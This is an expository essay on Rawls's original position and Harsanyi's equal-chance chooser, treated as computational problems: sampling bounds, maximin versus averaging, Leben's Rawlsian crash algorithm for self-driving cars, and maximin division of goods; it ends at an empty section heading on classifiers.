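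The most obvious drawback of these devices is that they yield only the best conception on a particular list. Rawls calls this an unsatisfactory way to proceed, and says that any argument for a conception is relative to some set of alternatives. In the earlier hospital example, Principle B won with a worst outcome of 3. Suppose a Principle C let urgent patients displace a routine patient only once, and its worst outcome was 4. If C were not on the list, the chooser would select B, and checking his arithmetic would not reveal the omission.

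Philosophers have proposed additions to Rawls's list. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls later agreed that libertarian principles belonged on it and argued that his own were still preferable. The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick thought that a longer list wouldn't help, because the original position could produce only principles about the pattern of people's holdings, not about how they acquired them. In 2017 the philosopher Lara Buchak argued that the parties would choose a principle that gives extra weight to the worse off but does not always put the worst off first. If she is right, a conception that beats every alternative on Rawls's 1971 list can still lose to one proposed later.

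Critics have also said that Rawls arranged the choice to get the answer he wanted. He is open about this: "We want to define the original position so that we get the desired solution." His summary of the original position lists twelve features, including the knowledge and motives of the parties, with two or three options for each. These allow 31,104 combinations, of which he marks one as his own. Feinberg observes that there are thousands of alternative contract theories and that changing the description of the parties can change the principles they choose.

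Feinberg says the argument is circular, but not viciously so, because adjusting the description of the parties is part of Rawls's search for reflective equilibrium. This is a reasonable defence if Rawls's readers share most of the convictions he starts from. Feinberg adds that two people with no moral convictions in common could not begin such an argument.

The economist John B. Davis (2012) gives a harsher assessment in *Rawlsian Individuals*. He treats the original position as an imagined laboratory experiment and finds it badly controlled. Rawls, as the experimenter, puts his own principles at the top of the list, picks rivals he has spent years arguing against, and does the reasoning of the only subject himself. Davis speculates that Rawls revised the set-up through successive drafts until it gave the strongest possible support to the two principles. Davis thinks philosophers should argue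 for such principles directly, and that the imaginary subjects make the conclusion seem more objective than it is.

Davis's comparison fits Rawls only in part. An experiment should be able to surprise the experimenter. Rawls, however, says he is aiming for a strictly deductive argument, a "moral geometry", though he admits his reasoning falls far short of it. When a geometer chooses axioms that yield his theorem, people ask whether the axioms are acceptable rather than accuse him of bias.

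Davis also compares the single chooser to the dictator in a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow. Arrow proved that when there are at least three options, a method of combining individual rankings into a social one can meet a few reasonable conditions only if one person's preferences always prevail. But a dictator overrides people who disagree with him, and Rawls's parties have nothing to disagree about. A stronger objection is that Rawls removes disagreement by assumption, so his single chooser doesn't help much with combining the views of people who disagree.

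As an alternative, Davis proposes that theorists study the choice of principles as a complex adaptive system, in which many individuals keep adjusting to one another, producing patterns that nobody planned. He bases these individuals on the people in a later part of Rawls's book, who have different plans of life, limited foresight and aims that they fill in as they go. They try out strategies and keep those that work. Because chance events and the order of decisions affect the result, a researcher usually has to run a simulation to find out what it will be.

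Davis offers no model or simulation. He says that Rawls's two principles might emerge if people tended, as Rawls describes, to return love within families, reciprocate goodwill in communities, and develop a sense of justice under just institutions. But he thinks it safer to expect only that the principles would be stable and fair. He cites an experiment by the philosopher Francesco Guala as evidence that habits can turn into norms. Players in a coordination game had settled on a convention by the ninth round. In the tenth, Guala tempted one player to break it, and the others continued to follow it.

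The proposal would restore much of what Rawls left out, including differences between people and the ways they influence one another. It would also restore the work that Rawls avoided by leaving these out, since chance can send two runs in different directions and a researcher would need many runs for each set of starting conditions. Even then, he would learn only which principles tend to survive, and a principle can survive without being just. Rawls makes this point about equilibria in general when he says that a balance of hatred and hostility can be stable. Davis expects fairness because he builds reciprocity into the individuals, so he too has chosen a set-up that favours a certain kind of result.

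### Representing reasons without a search

Many of Rawls's defenders would say that counting principles and positions misses the point, because nobody was supposed to run the original position as a search. Véronique Munoz-Dardé, a philosopher writing in IDEES, argues that it is meant to justify principles people already have available, not to discover new ones. Rawls states his two principles before arguing for them from the original position. On this reading, the veil excludes bad arguments, such as the wealthy man's case against welfare taxes, and leaves those that people could offer to anybody.

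Rawls moved towards this view. In *A Theory of Justice* he described the theory of justice as part of the theory of rational choice, but in a later book, as Munoz-Dardé reports, he called this "simply a mistake". He said instead that his account used rational choice within a larger argument about what is reasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that he gave up hope of a full deduction. Indefinitely many considerations might bear on the choice, and weighing them takes judgement.

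The argument for freedom of conscience shows why this kind of reasoning needs no table. A party who may turn out to have deep religious or moral convictions will not risk losing the right to live by them for a chance of extra income. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls thought anyone willing to take this risk did not understand what it means to have such convictions. If the argument is sound, it applies to every religion and every society, so the party doesn't have to imagine them one at a time. As with the hospital's shortcut of looking only at the worst combination of events, one general fact replaces many evaluations.

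The defence of Rawls therefore goes further than the reply that a theory can be a standard of rightness without being a decision procedure. People are supposed to be able to follow the argument to its conclusion, and the argument may be short even when the corresponding search would be endless.

But if the reasons alone justify the principles, the imagined choice may be unnecessary, as the philosopher T. M. Scanlon has argued. He would ask directly which principles people in society could justify to one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that agreement in the original position is like a rule of inference in a proof, which adds no premises but is still needed to reach the conclusion. Munoz-Dardé answers more modestly that imagining the choice from behind the veil helps people notice injustices that seem natural to them because they grew up under unjust institutions. Both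 answers give the device a use, but neither treats the parties' imagined agreement as a further reason to accept a principle.

So the objection that the chooser has too much to evaluate does little to weaken Rawls's own use of the original position. It is a more serious problem for a hospital that wants a machine to run the original position, because its board wants the machine to search for a charter to adopt, not to justify one the board already favours. If the board already knew which reasons mattered and which charter they supported, it could write the charter itself.

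Checking an answer is often easier than finding one, but to confirm that a charter proposed by the board is the best, the machine would have to rule out every rival. Even confirming that the charter's worst outcome is 3 means covering every position and situation. This is quick only if someone can supply a general argument like the one for freedom of conscience, and there may be no such argument about patients who miss appointments.

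The machine can compare a few charters for a few groups on an agreed measure. This is close to what Rawls's parties do, and it is feasible for the hospital. The board would then have to defend its choice of list, groups and measure, because the machine's comparison does not justify any of them. Rawls could at least offer an argument for each feature of his set-up.

A much faster machine would not give the result the kind of authority Rawls wanted either. He wanted the grounds for a public conception of justice to be evident to everyone when circumstances permit. A patient who learns that a program examined 10<sup>17</sup> entries and selected a charter still doesn't know why she has to wait longer than somebody else. The program would have to produce reasons she could assess, and extracting them might be much harder than finding the answer.

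Davis's complaint also applies more strongly to the hospital than to Rawls. A designer who cites a machine's output as evidence for a principle has run an experiment, and he can no longer say he was only setting out reasons. He should at least reorder the list, add rival principles he did not write himself, and vary the description of the parties, then report how often the answer changes.

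## Harsanyi's equal-chance chooser and estimation by sampling

Rawls reduced the chooser's work by shortening the list of principles and grouping the positions. Changing what the chooser needs to know about each principle can also reduce it. The economist John Harsanyi (1920–2000) described a choice made in ignorance of one's own place before Rawls did. His chooser picks the principle with the highest average outcome, instead of the one whose worst outcome is best, and can estimate that average from a sample without examining every case.

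### An equal chance of being anyone

Harsanyi (1953), in *Cardinal Utility in Welfare Economics and in the Theory of Risk-taking*, proposed that a person judges a society impartially if he doesn't know what his own place in it would be. He wrote that this would be the case if the person had an equal chance of getting each place, from first to last. The economist William Vickrey had sketched a similar idea in 1945, according to Mongin (2001), in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*.

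Vickrey's chooser doesn't know what his income will be, but he keeps his own tastes. Harsanyi's 1955 paper, *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, added that the chooser should judge each life by the tastes of the person who lives it.

Harsanyi illustrates both points in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* (1975), a review of Rawls's book. A wealthy capitalist who would be at best a minor official under socialism may prefer capitalism for that reason, but this is only a personal preference. He makes a moral judgement if he chooses as though he had a 1/*n* chance of being each of the society's *n* members under either system. Similarly, someone judging a dormitory menu that is heavy on fish should consider whether the students like fish, not whether he does.

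The chooser then maximises expected utility. He gives each outcome a number, its utility, multiplies it by the outcome's probability, and prefers the option with the highest total. As *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* explains, this rule follows from four axioms about preferences. If *u*<sub>*i*</sub>(*p*) is the utility that person *i* can expect under principle *p*, an equal chance of being anyone is worth

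(1/*n*) × [*u*<sub>1</sub>(*p*) + *u*<sub>2</sub>(*p*) + … + *u*<sub>*n*</sub>(*p*)],

which is the average utility. So the chooser always prefers the principle with the highest average.

In the hospital's choice between two booking rules, Principle A took patients in the order they asked, and Principle B let urgent patients displace routine ones. Suppose one patient in four is urgent and one week in ten falls in an epidemic. Under A, an urgent patient can expect 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 1 = 5.5. The other expectations follow the same way.

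| | Urgent patient expects | Routine patient expects | Average | Worst single outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principle A | 5.5 | 6.8 | 6.475 | 1 |
| Principle B | 7.8 | 5.7 | 6.225 | 3 |

Harsanyi's chooser selects A and the maximin chooser selects B.

Harsanyi thought that this conclusion needed very little moral theory. *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism* quotes his claim, from the 1955 paper, that rational impersonal preferences must rank societies by their average utility "without any additional ethical postulates". Mongin disagrees, because he thinks neither the step from impartiality to ignorance nor the step from ignorance to equal chances is logically compelling. The second step relies on a principle of the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, that someone with no reason to think one possibility likelier than another should treat them as equally likely. This principle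 faces well-known objections. Harsanyi also offers a reading in which equal chances express the moral principle that everyone's interests have the same weight. That is easier to accept, but Mongin replies that it assumes too much of what the argument was supposed to prove.

### Harsanyi's attack on maximin

Harsanyi accepted Rawls's thought experiment but rejected his decision rule, maximin, which selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose a New Yorker can take a dull, badly paid job at home or an excellent one in Chicago that requires him to fly there the next day. The worst outcome of staying is a poor job and the worst outcome of flying is death in a crash, so maximin requires him to stay, however safe the plane and however good the job. A person who always followed the rule could not cross a street or drive over a bridge, because either could kill him.

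Rawls would not use maximin here either. The traveller can estimate the odds of a crash, and he cares a great deal about gains above the minimum, so two of Rawls's three conditions for the rule fail. Harsanyi replies that maximin leads to sensible choices only where expected utility leads to the same or nearly the same choices. Where they differ, he says, expected utility always leads to the reasonable choice.

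Harsanyi also attacks the difference principle with the example of a doctor who has enough antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain only a few months of life. On his reading, the difference principle requires giving the drug to the cancer patient, who is worse off, while utilitarianism and common sense favor the patient it would cure. Rawls defends giving priority to the worse off by appealing to Immanuel Kant's principle that people should treat one another as ends and not only as means. Harsanyi replies that refusing someone a drug he had no prior claim to does not use him as a means. If it did, giving the drug to the cancer patient would use the other patient in the same way, and for a smaller benefit.

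In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) gave reasons for maximin as a standard of fair distribution that do not depend on using it as a rule for choice under uncertainty. The example of the flight to Chicago therefore does not bear on these reasons, but the antibiotic example does. Rawls answered examples like the antibiotic by saying that maximin was "a macro not a micro principle", unsuited to a doctor's treatment of his patients. In a postscript, Harsanyi called this defence "singularly inept" and applied the example to a whole country. A country also has to decide whether scarce medical staff should go first to the patients who would benefit most or to the most hopelessly ill, and its decision affects hundreds of thousands of people.

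This doesn't settle the matter, because Rawls isn't only counting people. His principle is meant for a society's main institutions, and it compares shares of primary goods, not months of life. The example is a stronger objection to a hospital adopting maximin in its charter, because the hospital does allocate treatment. It would need some other reason for always putting its worst-off patients first.

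### Rawls's reasons for refusing probabilities

According to Harsanyi, Rawls agrees that a completely ignorant chooser who uses probabilities at all should make them equal. But Rawls objects to using probabilities without empirical evidence, which the veil denies the parties. He adds that the parties must be able to justify their choice to others, including their descendants, and thinks this is easier if they have not relied on unsupported equal odds.

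Harsanyi answers that nobody can avoid using probabilities. He imagines offering someone a free choice between two bets, one that pays $100 if a certain candidate wins an election and one that pays $100 if the candidate loses. Anyone who takes the first bet acts as if the chance of a win is at least one half, and anyone who takes the second acts as if it is at most one half. By the same reasoning, a maximin chooser acts as if the worst outcome were certain or nearly so, and Harsanyi sees no justification for that belief. He also turns the point about descendants around, arguing that everyone except the worst-off person could complain that an ancestor had given the worst-off person's interests undue priority.

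The example of the bets shows less than Harsanyi wants. A cautious person might prefer $100 on the toss of a fair coin to either bet on the election. No probability fits this preference, since the chances of a win and a loss cannot both be below one half. Harsanyi's postulates of rationality rule out this preference, so his argument depends on whether it is irrational or only careful about unknown odds.

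Daskal (2015), in *Original Position Models, Trade-offs and Continuity*, finds a fundamental disagreement between Harsanyi and Rawls in one of these postulates, the continuity axiom. It says that if one outcome is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. For example, the outcomes might be, from best to worst, a high income with religious liberty, a modest income with religious liberty, and the loss of that liberty. The axiom then implies that some chance of losing the liberty, perhaps a minute one, is worth taking for the higher income. Rawls's parties refuse any such trade. If they are right to refuse, knowing the probabilities would not make them follow Harsanyi.

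### Estimating an average from random draws

The two rules take about equally long to apply to a written-out table, but a chooser who wants an average doesn't need the whole table. He can pick a patient and a week at random, work out how that patient would fare in that week under a principle, and repeat. The mean of the results approaches the principle's true average. Opinion polls work the same way, and a random poll of 1,000 people is about as accurate for a country of 300 million as for one of 3 million.

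Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, gives a sufficient number of draws. The figures below are calculations from that inequality and not results that Harsanyi or Rawls published. Suppose that all utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that the draws are independent. Then the probability that the mean of *n* draws misses the true average by *e* or more is at most 2exp(−2*ne*²). With *K* principles, the probability that at least one of the *K* estimates misses by that much is at most *K* times as large. Setting this bound equal to an acceptable chance of failure, *d*, and solving for *n* gives

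*n* = ln(2*K*/*d*) / (2*e*²)

draws per principle, rounded up. For an error of 0.05 and a 5% chance of failure, ten principles need 1,199 draws each and a million principles need 3,501. Making the list ten times as long adds only about 461 draws per principle. Halving the error is more expensive, since it multiplies the number of draws by four.

The formula doesn't include the number of positions or situations, so the result holds even if there are infinitely many. The hospital's 20 clauses allowed 1,048,576 charters, and full enumeration would have taken 3.6 years at a billion evaluations a second. The chooser needs only 3,511 draws to estimate the charters' averages, because he can reuse the same draws for every charter. This requires about 3.7 billion evaluations, which take less than four seconds at the same speed.

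Sampling does not shorten the list of charters, however. The same computer would need about 80 days for 40 clauses and over 300,000 years for 60. The list must also include every charter the chooser might adopt, because if he keeps rewriting a charter until it does well on the same 3,511 draws, it may do well only on those draws.

The chooser might overestimate one principle by 0.05 and underestimate the best one by as much, so the principle he selects is only guaranteed to have a true average within 0.1 of the highest. The hospital's Principles A and B differ by 0.25 on a scale of 0 to 10, or 0.025 on a scale of 0 to 1. To be 95% sure of ranking them correctly by this method, the chooser would need 14,023 draws for each. If he can't make that many, he can at least say that the two principles are close on average, and the board might then decide on other grounds.

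### Why random draws miss the worst outcome

Suppose that under one charter the booking system loses a patient's record in one case out of 10,000, and this is a disaster for the patient, with a utility of 0. The probability that 1,199 random draws include no such case is 0.9999<sup>1,199</sup>, or about 89%, so the chooser would probably report a worst outcome far better than the real one.

He could take more draws. About 30,000 would give him a 95% chance of finding a disaster of this frequency, but he would need about three million to have the same chance of finding a one-in-a-million disaster. Since he doesn't know how rare the worst outcome is, he can never be sure that he has taken enough. He can only make a weaker claim: after 1,199 draws under a single principle, he can be 95% confident that no more than about one case in 400 is worse than the worst one he has seen.

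The same disaster can lower a charter's average utility by at most 0.0001, which is 500 times smaller than the error the chooser has accepted. Harsanyi objected that maximin lets an outcome decide the choice however unlikely that outcome is, and sampling fails for maximin for the same reason. Missing the lost records therefore makes little difference to a chooser who agrees with Harsanyi, but a chooser who agrees with Rawls may have missed the only fact that mattered.

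Instead of using random draws to look for bad outcomes, the chooser can sometimes go straight to the worst situation, as in the earlier shortcut for the charter. To do this he needs to know something about how outcomes depend on circumstances, which he doesn't need to know to estimate an average.

### Averages within groups

A chooser can also combine the two rules by dividing people into a few groups, estimating the average outcome for each, and selecting the principle whose worst-off group has the highest average. This is closer to Rawls's own procedure than searching for the single worst outcome, because his representative positions are groups of this kind.

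Sampling works again, because each group's outcome is now an average. Five groups and ten principles make 50 pairs, and replacing *K* with 50 in the formula gives 1,521 draws per pair, or 76,050 in all. If every estimate is within 0.05 of the truth, each principle's estimated minimum is too. The chooser should draw from each group separately, because getting 1,521 draws from a group that contains 1% of patients would otherwise take about 152,000 draws from the whole hospital.

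In the hospital example, the worse-off group under A is the urgent patients, who can expect 5.5. Under B it is the routine patients, who can expect 5.7. So the combined rule selects B, as maximin did, even though A has the higher overall average.

The groups can be small, and a group can even be a single person. With ten principles and a million patients, each treated as a separate group, sampling would take 3,962 draws for each pair of patient and principle, or about 40 seconds in total at a billion evaluations a second. Averaging over situations makes sampling possible, and a chooser can do that while still comparing people one by one.

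He gives up concern for bad luck. If every patient has the same one-in-10,000 chance of a lost record, the risk barely lowers anyone's expectations, so it hardly affects the result of the combined rule. Yet among a million patients, about 100 will lose their records. A strict maximin chooser would count what happens to them, while the combined rule counts only what each of them could have expected beforehand. People who think that a fair chance is all anyone can claim will accept this, but Rawls's argument about religious liberty suggests that some losses are too serious to treat this way.

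### What sampling assumes

The chooser needs a probability distribution over cases to draw one at random. Harsanyi's equal-chance rule supplies only part of that distribution, because it gives each patient the same chance but doesn't specify how many are urgent or how often epidemics occur. Rawls's parties don't know such facts about their own society, so they could not draw a case this way.

A hospital can sample patients from its appointment records, but its chooser is then behind a thinner veil than Rawls's, and the result depends on the mix of patients in the records. With 25% of patients urgent, Principle A has the higher average, but with 35%, Principle B would. If patients who gave up trying to book are missing from the records, they have no chance of being selected. More draws reduce random error, but they don't correct a mistaken distribution.

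In one version of the theorem, Mongin drops the equal chances and lets each observer use his own probabilities. This avoids Laplace's principle, but people then typically have unequal weights in the average, and two observers can reach different conclusions. A chooser who distrusts any single distribution could test each principle under ten distributions and judge it by its lowest average. With ten principles, this takes 1,659 draws for each pair of principle and distribution. This restores some of Rawls's caution with little extra computation, but somebody still has to decide which ten distributions to include.

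The calculation also assumes that utilities have known limits. If the worst loss could be 100 times as large as the ordinary range of utilities, keeping the same error on the ordinary scale would take about 10,000 times as many draws, or about 12 million per principle instead of 1,199. A party who would accept no chance of losing religious liberty rejects the continuity axiom. No finite number can represent that loss, so Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply and sampling no longer guarantees an accurate estimate.

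The utilities of different people must also be comparable. Multiplying all of one patient's utilities by ten still describes his preferences correctly, including his preferences among gambles, but it gives him ten times the weight in the average. Harsanyi and Rawls both reject rescaling everyone's utilities to run from 0 to 1 as a way to prevent this, because equating everybody's best and worst possible levels requires an arbitrary moral assumption. Hoeffding's inequality requires one common scale with known limits, and some people's utilities may never come near either limit.

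Harsanyi thinks such a scale exists in principle. He argues that the same psychological laws govern everyone's preferences, so if he had another person's biological inheritance and life history, he would have that person's utility function too. He concedes that in practice people know too little to make these comparisons without error, but points out that they make them all the time, for instance when they decide which friend needs their help more.

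Mongin replies that knowing how satisfied people are is not the same as preferring one life to another. In his version of a fable by La Fontaine, a banker would rather be poor and lighthearted like the shoemaker, while the shoemaker would rather be rich and worried like the banker. Both may understand the two lives perfectly. If observers can differ like this, each has his own average, and taking more draws will not make those averages converge. Arrow raised a related doubt in his review of Rawls, where he thought that a standard everyone could accept might be impossible when people are really different, particularly in their life experiences.

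Maximin requires knowing only who is worst off, not how much one person's gain outweighs another's loss. Harsanyi himself recommends maximin as an approximation in work on income tax, partly because it depends less on detailed comparisons between people. Averaging therefore requires fewer evaluations than maximin but more information about each one. The combined rule also requires that information, since it averages over people within each group.

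Finally, the chooser needs enough time to simulate the draws. If each draw takes a second, ten principles need about 3.3 hours and a million principles about 111 years. If the simulation wrongly assumes that people will keep booking appointments under a new rule, every draw contains the same mistake. A hospital with only a few booking rules to compare can avoid simulation by randomly assigning 1,199 patients to each rule and recording what happens. A trial of this size is realistic, but it would not show how a rule works once everyone is subject to it, because patients under different rules would be competing for the same appointments.

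## Rawlsian rules in cars, allocation and classifiers

Rawls's parties and Harsanyi's chooser both have to select a principle. A programmer can skip this step by assuming that the parties have already chosen one, usually maximin, and writing a program that only applies it. The program then compares actions, divisions of goods or classifier settings instead of principles. Researchers have proposed such programs for cars that cannot avoid a crash, for sharing out goods, and for classifiers, which sort people into categories such as likely and unlikely to repay a loan. Some of these programs need almost no computation, and others involve NP-hard problems.

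### A table of survival probabilities

The philosopher Derek Leben designed a program of this kind for self-driving cars in *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017). When every action will probably hurt somebody, the car estimates each person's probability of survival under each action. It then takes the action a self-interested person would agree to from a fair starting position. Leben follows Rawls in assuming that this person would use maximin.

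Suppose a car carries one passenger, and four pedestrians step into the road too close for it to stop. It can either brake and go straight or swerve into a wall.

| | Passenger survives | Each pedestrian survives | Lowest probability | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 4.00 |
| Go straight | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.99 |

Maximin sends the car straight, because 0.25 is more than 0.20. On average, going straight kills three people and swerving kills one. The number of pedestrians doesn't affect the result, so maximin would also send the car straight at forty people with the same chances.

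The computation is trivial. Finding the lowest number in each row and then the higher of the two takes nine comparisons. Real vehicles have more than two options, but still a manageable number. *Ethics for Robots* (Leben, 2019) describes an autonomous wheelchair at the University of Michigan that considers about 400 possible paths and updates its route up to five times a second. With five people nearby, applying a maximin rule would mean processing up to about 10,000 numbers a second, which any phone could do.

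Getting the numbers right is much harder. Leben would base them on records of past accidents, using each object's relative speed and angle, how well a vehicle protects the person, and the person's age and size where the car can detect them. In the example, a small error would reverse the decision. If the passenger's true chance of surviving a swerve is 0.26 instead of 0.20, maximin favours swerving. If the car based each of the two deciding figures on 100 comparable accidents, random variation alone would put them in the wrong order about one time in five. The expected number of survivors is far less sensitive here, because swerving would still save 1.5 more lives on average if all ten probabilities moved by 0.05 in the least favourable direction.

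*How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017), a summary of Leben's paper, makes the same point with worse odds. The pedestrians have a 0.05 chance of surviving if the car slows down, and the passenger has a 0.01 chance if it swerves, so the car slows down. It would swerve if the two figures were reversed.

A defender of maximin can answer that such an error is small by the rule's own standard, because the worst-off person gets a chance of 0.20 instead of 0.25. The objection should persuade only people who think that the other two expected deaths also matter.

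### Breaking ties

Maximin needs a further rule for actions whose lowest values are equal, and Leben has proposed two. Suppose the passenger's chance of survival if the car swerves and each of the four pedestrians' chances if it goes straight are all 0.20. In the 2017 version, the car ignores every value equal to the tied minimum and compares the rest. Going straight leaves the passenger's 0.99 and swerving leaves the pedestrians' 0.95, so the car goes straight. In the book, Leben switches to leximin, which removes only one tied value from each action. The next-lowest values are then 0.20 for going straight and 0.95 for swerving, so the car swerves.

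Leben changed the rule because the old one could fail to favor an improvement that hurts nobody. For three people, it ranks payoffs of (1, 2, 2) and (1, 1, 2) equally, although the first is better for one person and worse for no one. Leximin ranks the first higher, and he proves that it always selects an option that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off than the alternative.

Leximin, however, gives the number of people in danger a strange role. At an exact tie, the three additional pedestrians determine the choice, but if the pedestrians' chance rises from 0.20 to 0.2001, those three no longer count. A car that rounds its estimates to one decimal place will find many ties and will often save the larger group, while a car that keeps six places will hardly find any. The choice would then depend on the number of decimal places, which nobody would want.

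Rawls probably didn't mean anything this strict either. *Who are the least advantaged?* (2006) says he intended the difference principle to give priority to the total or average benefit of the least advantaged group, which includes more people than the very worst off. The paper finds that several plausible ways of defining this group lead back to something close to leximin if the resulting preferences must not be circular. If the group consists of everyone below some level of benefit, the principle can allow significant adding up of benefits across people.

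A car could follow this idea by adding up how far each person's chance falls below, say, 0.5. Swerving leaves a shortfall of 0.30 for the passenger, while going straight leaves 0.25 for each of four pedestrians, or 1.00 in total, so the car would swerve. This rule still ignores improvements for people who are already fairly safe, and a small error in one estimate changes the totals only slightly, but someone would have to justify the choice of 0.5.

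### Chances and outcomes

Keeling (2017), in *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, argues that there is reason to reject Leben's answer. Among other things, he doubts that the table measures a primary good. Survival is a primary good, but a probability of survival may not be, so Leben's parties are choosing between gambles over a primary good rather than shares of it.

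This affects the result because after the crash each person is either alive or dead. Suppose it were certain that going straight would kill three of the pedestrians and that swerving would kill only the passenger. The worst outcome would be a death either way, so leximin would compare the second-worst outcomes. The second-worst outcome is another death if the car goes straight and a survivor if it swerves, so the car would swerve. Keeling notes that leximin with complete information saves the greater number when one person's life is weighed against many. The car in the table goes straight only because it applies the rule to chances before anyone knows who will die.

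Keeling's argument also uses the axioms of expected utility, including the Archimedean property, which is closely related to the continuity axiom that Harsanyi and Rawls disagree about. Maximin violates this property because it rules out even the smallest risk of the worst outcome, which Harsanyi criticized with his example of the flight to Chicago. Leben himself mentions that about 210 of the three billion people who took commercial flights in 2013 died, and that most people willingly accept such a risk.

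Leben's book contains a reply to Harsanyi that bears on the dispute, although he does not answer Keeling by name in its chapters on programming ethics and avoiding collisions. Leben concedes that parties who know the make-up of the population would choose the utilitarian rule. He prefers to deny them this knowledge because he thinks the rule they would then choose always produces cooperation among self-interested people, and utilitarianism does not.

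That may be a reason to adopt maximin as a general rule, but it doesn't fit the collision table well. A party who sees the table knows that there are five people and how each would fare. Leben even justifies moving to the next-lowest value by saying that the party has an equal chance of being the next person. If the party may use equal chances there, he can also use them from the start. His chance of survival is then 0.80 if the car swerves and about 0.40 if it goes straight. Experiments by Karen Huang and colleagues suggest that people who reason this way are more likely to favour saving the larger number.

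### What counts as being worst off

Leben's program also depends on decisions about what to measure. One objection is that survival probabilities leave out how long people have to live. In an endnote, Leben imagines one person with a 0.5 chance of surviving and 30 more healthy years to expect if they do, and another with a 0.8 chance and 5 years. Multiplying gives 15 and 4, so the person with the better chance of surviving becomes the worse off. He thinks a chooser behind the veil could justify this adjustment, but he worries that it comes close to weighing people by their social value.

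Leben also measures changes in primary goods instead of levels. In one of his examples, Ethan starts with 12 units and Sean with 34. One action would leave them with 33 and 48, and another with 28 and 59. The first action gives Ethan 21 more units and Sean 14, while the second gives them 16 and 25. (Leben's text has 14 instead of 16, but the error doesn't affect his conclusion.) The smallest gain is 14 under the first action and 16 under the second, so his program selects the second. But Ethan is poorer than Sean either way, and he would end up with more under the first. Rawls compares shares of primary goods, so a program that followed Rawls more closely would select the first action.

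Another objection is that the rule penalises caution. A motorcyclist with a helmet is more likely to survive a crash than one without, so a car that must hit one of them will hit the one with the helmet. Leben replies that this won't stop anybody wearing a helmet, because such dilemmas are extremely rare and helmets save lives in ordinary accidents. This is convincing as a prediction. He answers the charge that the rule is unfair to the careful rider by saying that the program doesn't aim at anybody, and that if leximin really is the best procedure from the original position, its result is fair by definition. That won't persuade anyone who doubts, as Keeling does, that leximin is the best procedure.

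Leben gives up part of the rule in his design for a working car. He suggests treating the road as a landscape in which obstacles are hills and the destination is a valley. The car rolls downhill, and the height of each hill depends on how much a collision there would harm the worst-off person. This is easy to compute, but the car adds the pull of the destination to the push of the obstacles, so a strong enough pull can outweigh a risk to somebody. Leben accepts this, but Rawls's parties would hardly agree to it, since they rank the worst-off position first and do not trade it against somebody else's arrival time.

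### Dividing goods

The collision table already lists every option. A program that divides goods among people, however, usually receives only a list of the goods and what each is worth to each person, and the number of possible divisions can be enormous.

If the goods are divisible, this causes little trouble. Suppose two hospital wards share one nurse and one physiotherapist. Ward 1 values a full week of the nurse's time at 10 and a full week of the physiotherapist's at 2, while Ward 2 values each at 6. The maximin division gives Ward 1 three quarters of the nurse's time. Ward 2 gets the remaining quarter and all of the physiotherapist's time, so each ward receives a value of 7.5.

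In general, let *v*<sub>*ij*</sub> be the value of all of good *j* to person *i*, and let *x*<sub>*ij*</sub> be the fraction of it that person *i* receives. If half a good is worth half as much as the whole and values add up, the program has to

maximise *t*, subject to Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *v*<sub>*ij*</sub> *x*<sub>*ij*</sub> ≥ *t* for every person *i*, Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *x*<sub>*ij*</sub> = 1 for every good *j*, and every *x*<sub>*ij*</sub> ≥ 0.

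The number *t* is the worst-off person's total. The constraints are that nobody gets less than *t* and that the fractions of each good add up to one. This is a linear programme, meaning the goal and constraints use only sums of variables multiplied by fixed numbers. There are infinitely many divisions, but computers can find the best one in polynomial time, and standard software solves linear programmes with many thousands of variables.

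If the nurse and the physiotherapist each have to spend the whole week on one ward, the best minimum drops from 7.5 to 6. Finding the best division also becomes much harder in general. Suppose two people must divide five items, worth 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4 to either of them. A natural method is to hand out the items from most to least valuable, always to the person who has less so far. The first person gets 8, and the second gets 7 and then 6. The first then gets 5, which brings both to 13, and the last item leaves them with 17 and 13. A better division gives one person 8 and 7 and the other 6, 5 and 4, so that both have 15.

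With five items there are only 16 ways to split them into two piles, ignoring who gets which, so a program can try them all. Sixty items would take about 18 years at a billion splits a second. The problem is NP-hard even for two people who value everything equally, because a fast method would also determine whether any list of numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. The earlier method for choosing transfers, which keeps a record of reachable totals, works here too if the values are small whole numbers. With many people, though, the problem is NP-hard even when the numbers are small.

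Computer scientists know the version in which people value the items differently as the Santa Claus problem, a name Nikhil Bansal and Maxim Sviridenko gave it in 2006. Santa has presents that he cannot cut up, the children value them differently, and he wants the least happy child to be as happy as possible. In 2005, Ivona Bezáková and Varsha Dani showed that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can always give the least happy child more than half of what the best division would give.

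Special cases are easier. If all the children agree on what every present is worth, polynomial-time methods can come within any fixed percentage of the best minimum. If each present has a single value but some children don't want it at all, known methods guarantee nearly a quarter of the best minimum. That is a weak guarantee for maximin, which is meant to protect the worst-off person, because it allows a child to receive 4 when another division would have given every child at least 15.

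Santa could also use lotteries. If *x*<sub>*ij*</sub> is the probability that child *i* receives present *j*, the expected values obey the same constraints as before, so the linear programme finds the lottery with the best minimum expectation. For the five items, tossing a coin for each one gives both people an expected value of 15, but one time in 16 the same person wins every toss and the other gets nothing. Maximin is easy to compute for expectations but NP-hard for what people actually receive. Keeling's objection to the collision program depends on the same difference between expectations and outcomes. A designer who applies maximin to expectations because they are easier to compute therefore changes the rule from one that protects what people receive to one that protects their prospects.

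### A welfare constraint for classifiers

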